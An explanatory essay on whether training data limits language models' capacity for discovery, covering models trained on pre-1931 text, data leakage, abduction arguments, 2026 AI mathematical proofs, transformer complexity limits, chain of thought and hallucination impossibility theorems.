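Several teams have trained models from scratch on historical documents to keep the answer out of the training text. Levine and colleagues built talkie, the largest such model they know of, and trained it on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. It did worse overall than its twin trained on modern web pages, but the two performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

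The team then asked talkie to write Python programs, a task no one in 1930 could have described. The prompt contained a few example programs, and the model had 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. However, models trained on older text improved slowly as the team used more computation. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

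Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copies an example and varies it slightly could also find the right change in 100 attempts.

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and examples, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for working out why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain certain observations. These included the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the light given off by hot objects and radioactive decay. Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports that this version's score on a physics evaluation peaked at 0.58 during training, and that a later version did better.

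This task is easier than the Einstein test. Physicists around 1900 had to decide which of many oddities were worth a new theory, whereas Hla chose the decisive ones with hindsight. The rewards could also give the model modern knowledge, because their designer knows which explanations turned out to be right.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe occasionally produced statements about a moving Earth. These never formed a coherent sun-centred theory. A version trained without the specialised astronomy texts produced such statements more often, so they were probably closer to noise than to insight. With only 110 million parameters and about 30 million tokens of training text, the model may have been too small to keep an explanation consistent over several sentences.

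### Why neither success nor failure would settle much yet

When one of these models fails to make a discovery, we learn little about whether text from before the discovery is enough to make it, because the models are weak at everything. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, including their own TypewriterLM, on ARC, a set of school science questions. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913.

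| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC, easier questions | ARC, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the questions have four options, so GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder ones. Some questions may assume later science, which would make the historical models look worse than they are. Even so, a model at this level would be very unlikely to invent general relativity, whatever its training text contained.

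Training talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations, a five-thousandth of the 10^26 that a leading model might use. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. Training it would take about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a three-hundredth of 10^26. Repeating the text, rewriting it or adding reinforcement learning could improve such a model, but the limited supply of old text will make a fair test difficult.

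A success would also be hard to interpret, because later text leaks into the training data. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the current one produces information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some documents carry the wrong date, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". For general relativity, one later footnote about curved space might spoil the test.

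Post-training is another source of leaks. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and their earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an example answer to contain only words from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

### Materials recorded after training

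Researchers can use much stronger models if they test them on recent discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, took two open-weight models whose training text ended in mid-2024 and trained them further on entries from the Materials Project, a public database, as it stood in November 2024. They then tested the models on chemical formulas that first appeared in the database between then and September 2025. The models had to name the exact formula from a list of elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition hidden.

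Both models recovered some of the new formulas, so they could find entries missing from their training data. This is a modest kind of discovery because it fills a gap in a known pattern without requiring a new principle. A formula that is new to the database may also have appeared earlier in a scientific paper.

The team mainly wanted to know which training data helped, so they varied the share of examples whose combination of elements occurred only once in the training set, from none to all. Models trained on more of these one-off examples found more new formulas. The same was true in a second task, predicting a change to a DNA sequence that would give it a particular pattern of activity.

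A rule from statistics called the Good–Turing estimate suggests why. If 30% of the items in a large sample are of types that occur only once, there is roughly a 30% chance that the next item will be of a type not seen at all. A model whose probabilities match its data should therefore give about 30% of its probability to things it has never encountered. Some of these are true and some are false. Leaving out small correction terms, Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the expected probability D of producing a true, unseen statement satisfies

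α(1 − ρ)(m − c) ≤ D ≤ β(m + c)

Here m is the share of one-off facts and c measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the data. Each plausible unseen candidate has a chance between α and β of being true, and ρ is the share of the model's probability for unseen statements that goes to implausible ones. With m = 0.5, c = 0, α = 0.1, β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, D lies between 2.5% and 20%. α and β are hard to estimate, so the formula is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size.

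A model that proposes more true candidates also proposes more false ones. If a fifth of its probability for plausible candidates falls on true ones, it will produce four false candidates for every discovery. In the experiments, too, the models proposed more wrong formulas as well as more right ones when the share of one-off examples rose. The increase in right formulas remained when the researchers held the number of different element combinations fixed, but it disappeared when they trained a model on the same examples three or five times.

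Models have trouble recalling the long-tail facts from earlier experiments, but training on those facts seems to make them more likely to propose things that nobody has recorded. Whether that is useful depends on how easily someone can weed out the false proposals.

### The argument that models cannot jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees a more fundamental obstacle than size or leaks. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction (inferring a general rule from many cases) and increasingly good at deduction (working out what follows from given premises). But *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that they lack the kind of abduction (inventing an explanation for a surprising result) that produced general relativity.

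In Zahavy's view, neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity was already extremely accurate, so induction had almost no errors to correct. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have gained little by replacing Newton's theory. Deduction has to start from premises, and the necessary premises were missing.

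Einstein found the central premise of general relativity by imagining someone in free fall, who would feel no gravity. A person in a closed box accelerating through space could not tell the acceleration from gravity. Zahavy argues that this step depended on a sense of how falling feels. A model that has only text lacks this sense, so Zahavy proposes connecting models to realistic physical simulations where they can act.

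The claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. According to The Decoder, Zahavy concedes that models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. The dispute is about causes that nobody has yet described.

Zahavy's evidence is a single case, and Einstein's way of finding the theory may not be the only one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in fixed units of E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object would give off infinite energy, and Planck's assumption avoided that result. He reached it by working on equations, without imagining any sensation. But he started with more than Einstein did, including a formula that already fitted the measurements.

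Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum field theory. This shows that the equations don't depend on the thought experiment. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have found them that way in 1911, because quantum field theory did not exist then and Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to derive.

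Balani and Panda propose that a system will give up a basic rule only if there is a physical penalty for being wrong, which language models lack. They point out that a model uses no more energy for a wrong answer than for a right one, but they don't show why the penalty has to be physical. Reinforcement learning penalises wrong answers without changing how much energy they take, and a model can also compare a theory with its consequences while thinking. Balani and Panda list experiments that could test their proposal but haven't carried them out.

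The weakest step in Zahavy's argument is the inference that a model without an error signal can't produce new premises. A model doesn't need a large prediction error to propose a principle, because someone can ask it for many. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could notice the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism, discard faulty assumptions by trying different combinations, and derive general relativity from the right ones. If so, the remaining question is whether the right premise would appear among the candidates often enough to be found. Like the question of how often a model solves a problem in many attempts, this can't be settled by an argument about what abduction is.

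Part of Einstein's delay came from a mistake in deduction. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations by 1913, but Einstein rejected them because he wrongly believed they disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. He took two more years to correct this. A system that checked each derivation might have prevented that delay.

### Theorems that no training text contained

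Open problems in mathematics are a better test than historical discoveries, because a developer can use the strongest available model without any risk that its training text contains the answer. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first AI proof of historical significance and reports that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and then a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP.

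VP ≠ VNP is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For the permanent, we choose one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen numbers, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), they are

permanent = 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10

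determinant = 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2

A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, too many to add one by one. The determinant has a shortcut, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged. If we subtract three times the first row from the second, the rows become (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, and only one product is left to calculate. Repeating this on a table with 100 rows takes roughly a million steps. But the same subtraction changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so the shortcut doesn't work for the permanent. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps for n rows, which is about 10^30 for 100 rows.

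Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no fast method exists, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. A method is "fast" here if the number of additions and multiplications it uses stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3 or n^100. The example above shows only that one shortcut fails, while a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement of additions and multiplications, including those nobody has thought of.

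Anthropic released such a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the Anthropic proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(c × (ln n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (ln n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant c. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, although very slowly, so the expression eventually exceeds n^3, n^100 and every other fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker. Both are far below 2^n, so nobody yet knows how hard the permanent really is. The result also leaves the more famous question of whether P equals NP open. As Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, points out, an ordinary computer can also manipulate the individual bits of a number, and that might allow a shortcut that addition and multiplication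 do not.

The training text could have contained Valiant's question, the definitions and decades of partial results, but not the proof. A second result from the same week goes further by contradicting what many experts believed. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^ω operations. The schoolbook method gives ω = 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true value was 2. OpenAI's proofs show that it is exactly 9/4. A model that could only repeat the majority view in its sources would probably have answered 2.

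A finished proof only draws out what the axioms already imply, as Zahavy could point out, but the axioms don't specify which object to construct along the way. The OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture by constructing a counterexample with ideas from outside the problem's field. If that isn't abduction, then abduction matters less for discovery than Zahavy assumes.

Zahavy restricted the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences, but maintained that every field requires a jump of some kind. The mathematical results count against that general claim, but they don't show that a model could have found the premises of general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI in physics has become very good at prediction but still can't pose the right questions and invent guiding principles. The mathematical results are no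 evidence about that ability, because in each case people had already asked the question, including one from 1979.

### What reasoning cannot supply

The axioms of mathematics already determined how hard the permanent of a matrix is to compute before Valiant asked about it, so a proof required computation but no new observations. The same is true of finding the factors of a 300-digit number, and of proving any theorem that follows from axioms in the training text. The text doesn't limit which of these theorems can be found in principle, only which ones a model can find with the computation it has.

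In physics, several theories can be free of contradictions, and only observation can show which describes the world. Sometimes the observation is already in the training text. On 18 November 1915, Einstein announced that his new equations correctly gave the shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about since 1859. A model trained on text up to 1911 could have made the same check. It could also have predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, but could not have known that the prediction was right, because nobody measured the effect until years after Einstein completed the theory.

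For other discoveries, the old text contains neither the answer nor the means to check it. In 1998, astronomers found from the brightness of distant exploding stars that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Einstein's equations allow the expansion to speed up or slow down, so a perfect reasoner with a library from 1911 could have listed both possibilities but could not have determined which is true of our universe. A human physicist with the same library would have been in the same position. New measurements remove this limit of the dataset, which is a good reason to let a system that takes the Einstein test request experiments.

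## Which reasoning failures come from the architecture?

The 2026 models that proved new theorems could write out long chains of intermediate steps before giving a proof. A model that has to answer immediately is much weaker. Part of that weakness comes from how a transformer computes, so no training text can fully make up for it.

### Why one pass does a fixed amount of work

A transformer is a stack of layers, and it sends its input through the stack once for every token it produces. Each layer works on all the tokens at the same time, using only the output of the layer below. A model with 80 layers therefore has at most 80 consecutive stages of work to produce each token. A longer question increases the work in each stage but not the number of stages.

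This is no obstacle when the parts of a task are independent. A model can count the commas on a page by looking at all of them at once, since their order makes no difference. But suppose someone takes a row of five cups labelled A to E and swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, then BCADE, then CBADE. Doing the swap of positions 2 and 3 first would give ACBDE instead, so counting the swaps of each kind isn't enough to work out the final order.

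Following 1,000 swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the series, while the number of layers in a trained model stays the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC0. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input's length, and each gate checks whether at least, or at most, some number of its inputs are 1. A gate that checks for "at most three" outputs 0 when its inputs are 110011, because four of them are 1. Under a standard conjecture, tracking swaps of five objects lies outside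 TC0. If so, no transformer that answers at once can track every series of such swaps, regardless of the model's size or training data.

The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, as they do in real models. Older proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to much higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

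Merrill and Sabharwal stress a different caveat, that the theorem only applies to inputs that are long enough, so a given model may handle every short series perfectly. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how long a series small transformers can manage. Each item in the series was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained the models with the correct running result at every position. Models with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Each doubling of the number of layers nearly quadrupled the length, but every model still had a limit.

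This is a limit of the method, and it is firmer than the reversal curse, which developers can largely overcome by changing the training text. But the theorem doesn't explain every failure in a single pass. He and colleagues also tested a different set of 60 operations, for which a suitable fixed-depth circuit does exist. On long series of these operations, models that answered at once were right only a quarter of the time, because training hadn't found the circuit.

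Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from processing tokens in parallel, which makes transformers practical to train at large scale. Any equally parallel architecture would probably have a similar weakness. Reading tokens one after another lets an LSTM update the order of the cups after every swap, but it also makes the LSTM slower to train.

### What written steps add

A model can get past this limit without a change in architecture by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes starts another pass, which can use that token. A model that writes the order after each swap (BACDE, BCADE, CBADE) only has to work out one swap at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) calculated how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for a question of length n.

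| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still nothing that needs more than a very small working memory |
| About n | Tracking swaps, and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

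The proof of the lower two rows uses a transformer designed to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and looks back through its own text to find what the machine last stored in each place. The design idealises some details of real transformers, and the proof shows that suitable parameters exist but does not show that training will find them. The number of steps can also be impractically large.

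In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained to write the running result after each rearrangement were right every time, for series of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among 60 possibilities would give (1.7%).

Filler helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, and He and colleagues explain why it should help with some tasks and not others. Filler lets the model do more work in parallel, but the next step can't build on a result the model never wrote down.

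Models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, also failed, doing no better than guessing. The theorem alone can't explain this, since a four-layer model can follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass. These models probably failed to learn the larger steps.

He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning steps of open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows how much the tested models relied on those steps, but not that every model must rely on them, because nobody has proved how well a model could do on these problems in a single pass.

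A model can also take the extra steps without writing words, by feeding its internal activity back into itself. This has the same effect if the number of repetitions grows with the size of the problem. Diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over a fixed number of rounds, have the same limit as a single pass, though they are better at avoiding the reversal curse.

### Did the proofs of 2026 change the conjectures?

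The claim about swaps depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. That depth is enough to track swaps by combining them in pairs. If the two classes were equal, some fixed-depth circuit could track any number of swaps, and this argument against one-pass models would fail.

Nobody was close to proving the conjecture in June 2026. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers had no strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. The conjecture seems to have stayed open through the wave of AI proofs that autumn.

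Merrill and Sabharwal list the permanent among the problems that a single pass can't solve, again under a conjecture. The proof of VP ≠ VNP also concerns the permanent, but it doesn't remove the need for that conjecture, because it covers only computations built from addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no technique for dealing with the full power of computation.

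Another result is a warning against trusting conjectures too much. The exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. It holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive constant c. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, the new method takes roughly

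2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps for some constant C. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the number of steps eventually drops below 2^(cn) for any c. The transformer bounds don't use this hypothesis, but researchers had relied on it to derive many other results.

The bottom row of the table depends on P too. If P ≠ NP, no transformer can solve 3-SAT in general with a number of written steps that is a fixed power of n. No other ordinary computer can either, so this wouldn't be a weakness of transformers. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof was "not far", but Fortnow considers one far out of reach for both people and machines.

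### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Two widely discussed experiments seemed to show that transformers fail at reasoning in practice. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested models on tasks with many dependent steps, including multiplication. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time, and its performance on reasoning tasks worsened as the chain of dependent steps grew longer.

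The team also proved that, under certain assumptions, a wrong answer becomes almost certain as problems get larger. Multiplying by an n-digit number by hand means working out n partial products and adding them up. Suppose the addition is always perfect but each partial product has a 2% chance of being wrong. All the partial products are right about 90% of the time for a 5-digit number and 13% of the time for a 100-digit number. Mistakes rarely cancel out, so the chance of a wrong answer approaches 100% as the numbers get longer.

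But the same is true of a person working with pencil and paper at a constant 2% error rate, so the proof doesn't identify a flaw in transformers. The one-pass limit doesn't explain GPT-4's score either, because fixed-depth threshold circuits can multiply two numbers of any length (multiplication is in TC0). GPT-4 had evidently not learned a reliable method.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) made a broader claim, that models' failure on hard puzzles was a sign of a fundamental limitation. It tested models on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It compared models with thinking, such as DeepSeek's R1, to models without it, such as DeepSeek's V3. On easy puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or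 better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model.

The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply objects that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed longer answers than the models could write. It also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the 15-disk solution would take over 300,000 tokens, but the 10-disk solution would take only about 10,000, so the limit on length can't explain failures on puzzles of that size.

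Later experiments suggest that models often have the right method but make mistakes carrying it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. They did both accurately when each was tested separately. Without thinking, none of the Qwen and Gemma models could reliably do two steps in one turn. With thinking, they all could, and on turns with ten steps, larger models kept going for longer. A single pass has more than enough capacity for two additions, so the failures without thinking came from what the models had learned.

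Long puzzles were still difficult in 2026 for models without tools. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes most such failures to execution, and finds that models do better when they split a task into parts and check a few moves ahead. Tools mostly remove this difficulty. A program of about ten lines prints every move of the Tower of Hanoi, and a calculator multiplies numbers exactly, so a model that can run code only has to know which program to write. Thinking and tools therefore accounted for most of the improvement on tasks like these. Better training can reduce the number of errors per step, but it would have to eliminate them to make solutions of any length reliable.

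### Do small errors add up?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has turned the problem of accumulating mistakes into a general argument against models that write one token at a time. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises it, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of e = 1% per token and n = 1,000 tokens, the chance of an error-free answer is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For half of its answers of that length to be free of errors, the model would need an error rate below 0.07% per token.

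The formula reflects a real concern. In pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of text that someone else wrote, so it may never learn to continue from its own mistakes, as it must when it writes its own text. Reinforcement learning should reduce this problem, because the model then trains on its own attempts.

But this arithmetic assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that a wrong token can never be corrected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes the first assumption, citing a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. Most of the others are easy to predict. If 90 of the 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest had none, the whole text would be right 40% of the time.

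Correction makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a model splits the 1,000 tokens into 20 parts of 50, and a reliable checker examines each part before the model goes on. Each part is right with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%, so the model needs 1.65 attempts per part on average and writes about 1,650 tokens to reach a fully correct answer. If the checker could only judge complete answers, the model would have to write about 23 million tokens.

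Checking can also be easier than solving. He and colleagues point out that a single pass can verify a series of running results it couldn't have produced, because it can compare each result with the previous one in parallel. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives an exponential decay much like LeCun's, but it assumes that each step loses a fixed share of the model's advantage over chance. Even in that analysis, breaking the work into segments stops the losses from building up.

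The long proofs that models wrote in Lean in 2026 are strong evidence against the general argument. Lean is a language in which a program checks every step, so a proof is valid only if every step is correct. The models could write these proofs because Lean reports errors and they could try again.

Without a reliable checker, errors can still be serious. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but in some runs every model lost track of what it was doing and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the model's memory filling up. They don't fit a steady decay, since most runs went well, but they show that one mistake can make others more likely.

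### Humanity's Last Exam

A large performance gap can close without anyone learning what caused the gap. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025 and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Models can now answer some questions they could not answer in early 2025, so whatever held them back on those questions was not a fundamental limit. But nearly everything changed between the two scores, including the training text, the amount of computation, the reinforcement learning and the length of thinking. The newer model could also use tools, so it may have looked up some facts it had not stored. Many of the questions have been public since 2025, and some may have been in its training text.

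Because the two scores alone can't separate these causes, doing so would take experiments like the one that crossed old and new datasets with old and new model recipes. For example, a developer could test the same model with thinking and tools switched on and off, then retrain it on different text.

### What models still get wrong

The strongest models still fail at most of the hardest problems people give them. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that these were under 10% of the problems the company's AI had attempted. The failures are weak evidence about the architecture, because people had also failed to solve these problems, and more thinking or a new idea might be enough to solve many of them.

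A task with a known method is more informative. He and colleagues described the 60 rearrangements in words, as orientations of an object, and asked open-weight Qwen3 models which orientation the object would have after a series of rotations. The prompt listed the effect of every rotation on every orientation, so a person could find the answer by looking up one entry per rotation. With thinking enabled, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. On longer series of up to 16 rotations, no model scored above 7.5%.

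The Qwen3 models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores don't measure what the strongest models can do. The one-pass limit doesn't explain the failures either, because the models were allowed to think and each step was a single lookup. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained on the same underlying task followed 128 steps without an error, so a transformer can learn the procedure. The larger models' failures probably came from their training or from the difficulty of finding the right entry in a long prompt.

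## What do the impossibility arguments prove?

Some researchers have tried to prove that every language model, present or future, must fail in certain ways. Much of their work concerns hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact.

### Building a truth that every model gets wrong

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a function that takes a question and produces an answer in finite time. Another function, f, gives the one correct answer to every question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it ever gives a different answer from f. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

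Suppose there are only three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. A fourth model would also get a question wrong, because we can add a fourth question and make its correct answer the opposite of that model's answer. The same procedure works for an infinite list of models.

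Training doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues give each version of a model its own row in their table, from the untrained network to the network after any number of training examples, so adding data only produces a version the table already includes.

If a computer program can list the models, it can also compute f. Such a list can include every program that finishes within a time limit set by a fixed power of the question's length, and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this group. No program can list all the computable systems that always give an answer, so they prove instead that each such system gets some computable f wrong, where f can differ from system to system.

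*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a single f for which every computable system gets some question wrong. That f can't be computable, because a program that computed it would answer every question correctly.

The impossibility arguments prove limits in principle for transformers, any future architecture and models that think before answering. Because these limits apply whatever the training data, they don't support the claim that training text is what limits models.

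These arguments also don't show that models must be wrong about our world. The construction chooses the correct answers in the table to contradict the models' answers. If question 1 asks whether Paris is in France, model A's "yes" is right in our world, but the construction makes "no" the correct answer. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real one, real models must hallucinate too. But the proof shows only that each model fails for some possible set of correct answers, and gives no reason to think that set describes anything people ask about. Xu and colleagues also accept that the theorem for individual systems doesn't apply to a model that gets information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

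### Infinitely many errors, but how often?

Some kinds of questions have fixed correct answers, yet no computable system can answer all of them correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the diagonal argument and adds the best-known example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always answer this correctly.

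A model forced to answer must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. Suppose it were wrong about only 50. A programmer could then attach a list of the 50 correct answers, and the model and the list together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that the diagonal argument produces infinitely many errors for each model, but their proof contains a mistake. The proof needs to keep returning to every model, but it chooses the model for question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof uses each model only once. The claim is still true, and Xu and colleagues prove it by making the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. Every model is then wrong on its own question and every later one. This proof requires questions with many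 possible answers.

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error in practice. Suppose that users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and gets all the others wrong will give users a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

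Suzuki and colleagues prove this observation as a theorem. For any f and any fixed pattern of questions, a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as we like, given enough correct examples drawn from the same pattern. They object to journalists and researchers citing diagonal proofs as evidence that people must accept hallucinations. They blame hallucinations that cause trouble in practice on the data or the algorithm.

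Suzuki and colleagues' training method simply memorises answers, and it can need an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible questions of 20 characters, while Epoch AI estimates that there are 3 × 10^14 tokens of usable human text. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and show that no method can do much better without assuming something about the structure of language. Their theorem also doesn't protect against a user who deliberately looks for questions that the model gets wrong.

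We can't use either theorem to estimate how often a real model will hallucinate. The diagonal argument doesn't account for how often people ask each question, and the reply to it requires more data than anyone could collect.

### The price of saying "I don't know"

A model can avoid hallucinating by never giving a definite answer. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) therefore asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong.

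A small example shows why no computable system can correctly answer every question that has an answer. Suppose that a computable system F always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and that its definite answers are always right. Now we write a program P that takes the text of any program Q and asks F whether Q prints 1 when given its own text as input. P prints 0 if F replies "yes", and 1 otherwise.

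If F says "yes" about P, P prints 0, so F is wrong. If F says "no", P prints 1, so F is wrong again. F must therefore say "I don't know", even though the question has a definite answer. P prints 1, as anyone can see by running it.

Imamura applies a classical theorem of this kind to arithmetic. Given a standard set of axioms for addition and multiplication, no computable system that always replies can answer "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they refute. A system with no time limit could search through all possible proofs until it found one that settled the statement, but it would never reply if no such proof existed.

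The obstacle disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. There, a program can determine whether any statement is true, although Xu and colleagues note that the time required can grow doubly exponentially with the statement's length.

This limits in principle how much any one reliable system can cover. It doesn't show that any question is unanswerable by every system, since a different system could answer the question about P.

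### Facts that appear only once

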